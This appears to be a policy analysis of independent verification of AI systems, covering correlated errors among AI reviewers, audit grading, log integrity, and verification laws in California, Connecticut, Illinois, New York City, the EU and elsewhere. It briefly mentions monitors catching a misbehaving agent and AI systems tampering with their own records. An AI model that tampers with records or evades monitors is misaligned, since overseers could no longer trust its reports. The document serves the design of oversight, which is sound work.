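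Secrecy is much harder to justify at the hospital, because publishing the number of cardiac arrests with and without the tool reveals nothing about the model's design. Patients' records must stay private, but a developer shouldn't have the right to redact the totals, the uncertainty, the number of missing records or the method of analysis.

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the assessed company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court when someone has to take corrective action. The developer and the hospital would each get the findings relevant to their own part, without seeing the other's secrets. The public would get a standard statement of the evaluation boundary, the overall result and its limitations. That statement should include the outcome figures, since a patient learns very little from "the tool met its requirements".

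#### Is embedding worth having?

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators can examine sensitive systems securely, follow up on surprises and find weaknesses before they cause harm. They point out that inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. The pilot at Anthropic supports their argument, because one person found vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Gyges replies that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges the ties. The point about authority is the strongest. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money from the company.

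Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology and two co-authors worry about the social and intellectual closeness between evaluators and the companies' employees. Sharing an office is also unlikely to reduce that closeness. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite them, add that treating embedded work as the normal form of independent evaluation would organise the field around developers' questions.

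Both sides can be right, because embedding lets an evaluator see more without giving it power over the company. Embedding works well for checking claims about what happens inside a laboratory, such as whether monitors catch a misbehaving agent. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on that kind of risk, and recommend taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Someone who wants to know whether the warning tool helps patients would learn more by working at the hospital.

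### When the reviewer shares the system's blind spots

Verifiers increasingly use AI to read records and transcripts that are too numerous for people to read. If the verifier's AI is built on the same model as the system it checks, the two may make the same mistakes. This is a form of dependence that can exist even when the verifier's funding and access are independent.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which AI components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

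| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the records can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation reviews itself | Nothing, because they are the AI system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the AI system, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | Tampering by anyone after the records are logged |
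| 3 | An auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | Fabrication before the records are logged |

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the system it reviews gets the lowest grade on shared components, and a person who redoes the check gets the highest. The two systems can also share training data, safety filters, connected software and the computers they run on.

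The hospital example shows why sharing matters. The tool failed to flag 40 of the 200 patients who had an event. Suppose a verifier has an AI reviewer read the records of all 200 and pick out those whom the tool should have flagged, and the reviewer also overlooks one in five. The chance that both miss the same patient is

p² + r × p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that either one misses a patient (0.2) and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, they both miss 4% of the 200 patients, or 8, so the reviewer catches 32 of the tool's 40 failures. If r is 0.5, they both miss 12%, or 24, and the reviewer catches only 16. If r is 1, it catches none.

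Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. If each reviewer's errors have variance v and any two reviewers' errors correlate at r, the average of n reviewers has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent reviewers has variance v/k. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine AI reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. A panel of a thousand would still be worth less than two, because k can never exceed 1/r. (The same correction made the hospital's trial larger when patients on one ward had similar outcomes.)

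A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Using models from different companies evidently did not make their errors independent.

Having a doctor reread a random sample of the records would probably improve the check more than adding a tenth AI reviewer. But people and AI systems may both miss the hardest cases. In one experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. A verifier can measure shared misses directly by giving all its reviewers the same cases with known answers and recording which ones they miss together.

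Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would detect only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, not from real audits, so it shows how several weaknesses can compound but is not a measured detection rate. They assume, for example, that an internal team has a 0.6 probability of reporting a fault it has found, and that 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family as the audited agent have causes the two share.

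### Records that are genuine but incomplete

It makes sense to use the lowest grade as the overall grade because strength on one question often can't make up for weakness on another. A scrupulous university team with no ties to the developer will still reach the wrong answer if someone has deleted the logs from the worst nights. But the overall grade doesn't show what needs fixing, since an audit graded 3, 3 and 0 gets the same result as one graded 0 on all three questions. A scheme should therefore publish all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander also want.

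A verifier can protect records against later changes by having the hospital send a digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside witness. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log, and any alteration to the log would change it. This doesn't stop anyone from entering false data. The system would have to produce its records inside protected hardware that can prove which software was running to prevent that.

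A record that nobody has altered may still leave things out. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked its own collection of records from 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. The fingerprints of the partial readings would still have been genuine.

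They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. At the hospital, a tamper-proof log of every cardiac arrest on the wards would omit a patient who collapsed two days after going home. The verifier would need records from other hospitals and the register of deaths to find her.

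## What current AI schemes require

None of the AI-specific laws and standards adopted so far would require a verifier to look for the patient who collapsed at home. Most concern a developer's internal controls or the risk of catastrophe. They can be compared on five points: what the verifier checks, whether anyone measures what happens to people, whether anyone must show a benefit, who chooses and pays the verifier, and what the consequences of failure are.

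### California's verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI verification. SB 813, written by Sen. Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. A press release from McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says that SB 813's evaluations will help ensure that AI "remains safe and beneficial". An earlier version of the bill came closer to checking whether AI is beneficial.

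The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July. A seven-member state commission would have written two tiers of standards, a lower one for compliance with California law and an upper one for systems that went well beyond the law and achieved "demonstrable outcomes that promote the safety, efficacy, reliability, and security" of the system. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) were to be auditors with expertise in judging whether a system had done so.

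Even this wording didn't require net benefit. "Efficacy" might have meant only that the hospital's tool flags 160 of the 200 patients who go on to have an adverse event, and the outcomes it referred to were those that promote qualities of the system rather than the health of patients. Still, the commission could have used the wording to write a standard for assessing hospital tools by counting cardiac arrests.

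Legislators removed the commission and both tiers on 24 August. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer contains the words "efficacy" or "outcomes". It defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment.

An IVO could therefore accurately report that the warning tool with its safeguards causes 10 adverse events per 10,000 patients, without ever finding out whether it prevents 6 or 40. Nothing stops an IVO from measuring both. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and metrics, and the state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether the applicant can assess systems "in operation". A university team could apply with a plan to compare adverse events with the tool to those under ordinary care. But another applicant could propose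 to run a benchmark in an office, and both would receive the same designation unless the agency's criteria distinguish between them.

Hiring an IVO is voluntary. A company that hires one can choose which, and may pay it "reasonable market rates" as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is operationally and managerially independent of the company. The fee rule bars a company from paying for a favorable result directly, but it doesn't remove the incentive that undermined audits in Gujarat, where a factory could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

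A bad assessment has no automatic consequence for the AI system. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a material misrepresentation or a cybersecurity lapse. Each IVO must also report yearly to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, its application details, and changes in its governance or funding. An IVO needn't report how many systems it assessed or how many did badly, so the reports may not show legislators whether any IVO has ever given an unfavourable finding. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria.

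#### What an audit is worth in court

The main benefit for a company that volunteers may come in a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard "identified" through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a false alarm draws a nurse away from a patient, who dies, and the family sues the developer, the developer can tell the jury that an IVO audited the tool. The jury then decides how much that matters. Oddly, the clause concerns only the fact that an audit took place, not what the auditor found, though a sensible court would ask about the findings too.

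The original bill offered much more protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification by a private body would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems in their certified software. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer. The staff also warned of a race to the bottom, with certifiers lowering their standards to attract clients.

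The same analysis records that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these certifiers. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify, but opponents doubted whether any others would.

The legal benefit of an audit has shrunk a great deal since then. McNerney first agreed to reduce the defence to a presumption that the other side could rebut, and the final law gives an audit even less weight. The episode is still a good reason to keep prospective verifiers from writing their own entry requirements, though Fathom's interest doesn't show that independent verification is a bad idea. The enacted law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It doesn't guarantee a place for patients or other people affected by the systems, though the agency is to consult consumer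 and civil society groups "as appropriate".

#### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bill even after the August amendments. Its letter to McNerney, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), argues that the state is designating verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need verification or what an audit should examine. It adds that an IVO needs no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of its methods. It also objects that nobody has said how a standard becomes "identified". Finally, it warns that companies may feel forced to buy audits in case they are sued, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

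The complaint about competence is the strongest of these. A state title impresses buyers and juries, but the law leaves almost everything that would justify the title to an agency that hasn't yet written its criteria. The complaint about timing is weaker, because nobody has much reason to become a verifier if the state waits for mature verifiers before setting up any scheme. The letter's alternative is risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies would carry out on themselves. These are useful, but they don't give an outsider who distrusts the company any new reason to believe it.

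### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 deals with a different kind of work. Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits provide process evidence. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

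There may not be many AI audits to conduct, because legislators have repeatedly put audit requirements into AI bills and then removed them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several examples, including a bill on biased AI in health care that at one stage would have required developers to submit their systems to independent auditors. As of July 2026, the committee knew of no enacted California law that required an independent audit of an AI system.

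The register's rules on independence are more specific than SB 813's. Auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement (a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count);
- evaluate systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run;
- seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit;
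- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards. Under the final text, an auditor can deliver a favourable report and immediately ask the company for a job. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

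AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This requirement is worth copying, but the report goes to the company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it. A hospital could look up the auditor's name, procedures and certifications in the register, but not its findings.

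### Connecticut's pilot

Of the American laws discussed here, only Connecticut's mentions beneficial outcomes in its requirements for verifiers. Connecticut enacted it on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot from July 2027 to June 2030, with at most five independent verification organizations (IVOs).

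Each applicant must list the risks it will check for. For each risk, it proposes an acceptable level, measurable metrics that can show whether those levels "produce beneficial outcomes", a target for each metric with supporting data, and a way to keep checking that verified models meet the targets. For the hospital's tool, an applicant might set the acceptable level at 10 events caused per 10,000 patients, and then test for benefit by requiring total events to fall from 200 to 180 or fewer.

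The Act is less demanding. It names no comparator, and elsewhere it defines an IVO's job as checking adherence to best practices for mitigating risk and preventing harm. An applicant could present a 50% drop in the tool's false alarms as a beneficial outcome, and the state's Department of Consumer Protection would have to decide whether to accept this. The phrase is also hard to parse, because a level of risk doesn't produce benefits, and even a tool that nobody uses has a very low level of risk.

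The pilot's consequences are better designed. The state can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This gives the IVO a reason to care about what happens after it verifies a model. The IVO must also reassess a model after a material change, including a change in where or how people use it. This requirement is close to the idea of an evaluation boundary.

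A company can use verification in court only against private claims for injury or property damage, not against the attorney general or a state agency. The risk must also be within the IVO's approved scope. The company loses this protection if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction.

The Act requires IVOs to have policies on conflicts of interest but doesn't say who should pay the IVOs. If the companies under review pay, they can look for a lenient IVO among the five.

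The state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it begins. The department first has to approve the IVOs, which then have to find clients. A hospital that joined in January 2028 would have less than a year of data, and a single hospital of this size would need years to confirm a fall from 200 events to 170. The evaluation may also consider how many companies took part. Participation is much easier to measure than harm prevented, and legislators may be tempted to treat it as success.

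### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, much as in California and New York (DLA Piper, 2026). From January 2028, large developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act.

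The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and discloses its own conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and that violating the Act carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

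A developer can comply fully with a poor framework and still pass this audit. The audit does not count outcomes, but it would be unfair to criticise it for that, since nobody can wait for catastrophes to happen. The penalties are also small relative to revenue. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more than that. The developer also hires its own auditor. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

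Virginia has so far ordered only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission had to consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk exist, but the Act doesn't mention metrics of benefit. Fathom (2026) welcomed the law as the first state legislation to advance the IVO model.

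### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace or supplement these state schemes, but none had passed by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee's summary, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would hire one twice a year and give it unredacted records. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, so a developer could no longer pass by following a poor framework.

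Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists three major proposals as of December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers could no longer decide whether to let them in. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

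All three are mainly about dangerous models. A power to block such models would not cover a hospital tool that is harmless but ineffective.

### New York City's hiring audits

The American laws above are too new to have a record, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. The city's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially helps them choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

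The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This comes closer to measuring an outcome than most AI audits do, because reaching the next round matters to the applicant.

The audit still doesn't compare the tool with how the company's managers hired without it. Its result would be the same whether the tool had made hiring more equal, by raising the managers' ratio from 0.6, or less equal, by lowering it from 0.9. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 but be useless to everyone. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

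The rules on independence are fairly strict. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't be employed by the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still selects and pays the auditor.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such tools, or may have decided that their tools don't influence decisions enough to count. Employers make that decision themselves, and one with an embarrassing audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

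Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

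California's register relies on complaints as well. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but a company that has received a lenient audit won't report the auditor. AB 1405 helps by forbidding auditors to retaliate against employees who report them, but having a second team repeat a random sample of audits would help more.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. The developer has to manage risks, test the system, document it and complete a "conformity assessment" before putting it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the developer does this assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already required one, such as many medical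 devices.

In 2026 the EU deferred these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Notified bodies must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the systems they assess. Including competitors is a good idea that the Californian laws don't spell out. Notified bodies also can't take part in designing, marketing or using those systems, or sell related consultancy. In most cases, however, the developer pays the notified body and may choose any that is qualified.

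After launch, developers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents, such as deaths. These duties produce evidence about outcomes, but only harmful ones. Developers that break the rules for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

Benefits do factor into one decision under the Act. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how large and how likely the benefits of that use are. The developer of a listed system doesn't have to show that any of those benefits occurred.

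In Europe, the hospital's tool would have to meet a requirement about benefit that hiring software doesn't. The requirement comes from the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, not the AI Act. Makers must show, through a clinical evaluation, that a device's benefits to patients outweigh its risks, though they can sometimes rely on published studies or data from an equivalent device instead of running a new trial.

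### International standards and the UK

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assess how its systems might affect people and society, but not to show that anyone is better off. A certificate covers the organisation's management system, not its products.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, such as the competence of their auditors. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, which recognises that certifiers are paid by the clients they certify and that this may threaten their impartiality. Certifiers must identify and manage such threats and may not sell consultancy on management systems, but clients may still choose and pay them. A company that fails must correct the problem or lose its certificate. Failure has no other consequence unless a customer or regulator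 has made the certificate a condition of doing business.

Britain has concentrated on the people who do assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, the government judged the market too immature to gain much from accreditation. It planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurers need from developers. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Better training would help verifiers do any of the jobs in this section, but the roadmap doesn't require developers to hire them, and a client can still limit a skilled verifier to checking paperwork.

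### A certificate with levels

Papakonstantinou and colleagues found that none of ten governance instruments requires evidence of benefit, and they propose a certificate that would require it. Every certified system would have to meet a minimum standard on risk. To reach higher levels, a developer would need progressively stronger evidence that the system improves outcomes for the people it serves. Those people would help define what counts as an improvement. The results would be standardised enough for buyers to compare products and simple enough for non-experts to understand.

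A single pass mark that required outcomes would exclude new products, which have none to show. With levels, a developer can start at the bottom and has a reason to gather evidence. Germany's provisional listing of health apps is similar but has a deadline. The levels have none, so a developer could stay at the lowest one for as long as its product kept selling.

The proposal names no metrics or thresholds, and setting them is most of the difficulty. One certifier could give the hospital's tool the top level for a 2% fall in adverse events, while another could require 15%. One could also accept a before-and-after comparison that another would reject. To make the levels consistent, somebody would have to write a separate standard for each kind of use, with a comparator and a minimum study design.

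Buyers may also ignore the certificate. A hospital that wants to shorten stays may not pay extra for proof that patients do better, and if nobody does, developers won't fund the studies. Public purchasers could change this by requiring a certain certification level for particular uses. A health ministry, for example, might let hospitals try a tool certified at the lowest level but pay for routine use only at a higher one.

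The lowest level could do harm if people mistake it for approval. Suppose the minimum standard allows a tool to cause no more than 10 adverse events per 10,000 patients. The version of the hospital's tool that causes 10 and averts 6 would qualify, and could carry the certificate's logo although it leaves patients worse off. Calling the level "bronze" would make the mistake more likely, because bronze medals are awarded for doing well. A plain label such as "risk checked, benefit not shown" would be much more useful to hospitals, though less attractive to developers.

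The proposal's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, would face the same conflict as Fathom if it later sold the certificates. An organisation that earns money from each certificate benefits from an easy lowest level, because most of its customers would start there. The simplest precaution is for one organisation to write the standard and others to certify against it.

### The schemes compared

The table covers the schemes that lawmakers or standards bodies have already adopted.

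| Scheme | What the verifier checks | Are outcomes measured? | Must anyone show benefit? | Who chooses and pays the verifier? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Risks of an AI system | Only if the IVO proposes it | No | The company, if it wants an IVO | Nothing automatic for the system |
| California, AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | No | Usually the company | The auditor's report describes the deficiencies |
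| Connecticut pilot | Risks, against targets the IVO proposes | Yes, in principle | Partly, through "beneficial outcomes" | The state approves up to five IVOs; the Act is silent on payment | Correction, or loss of verification |
| Illinois | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | No | No | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Yes, without a comparator | No | The employer or vendor | Nothing for a poor ratio; fines for having no audit |
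| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management, testing and documentation | Serious incidents only | No | Often no outsider; otherwise usually the developer | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | An organisation's management of AI | No | No | The organisation | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
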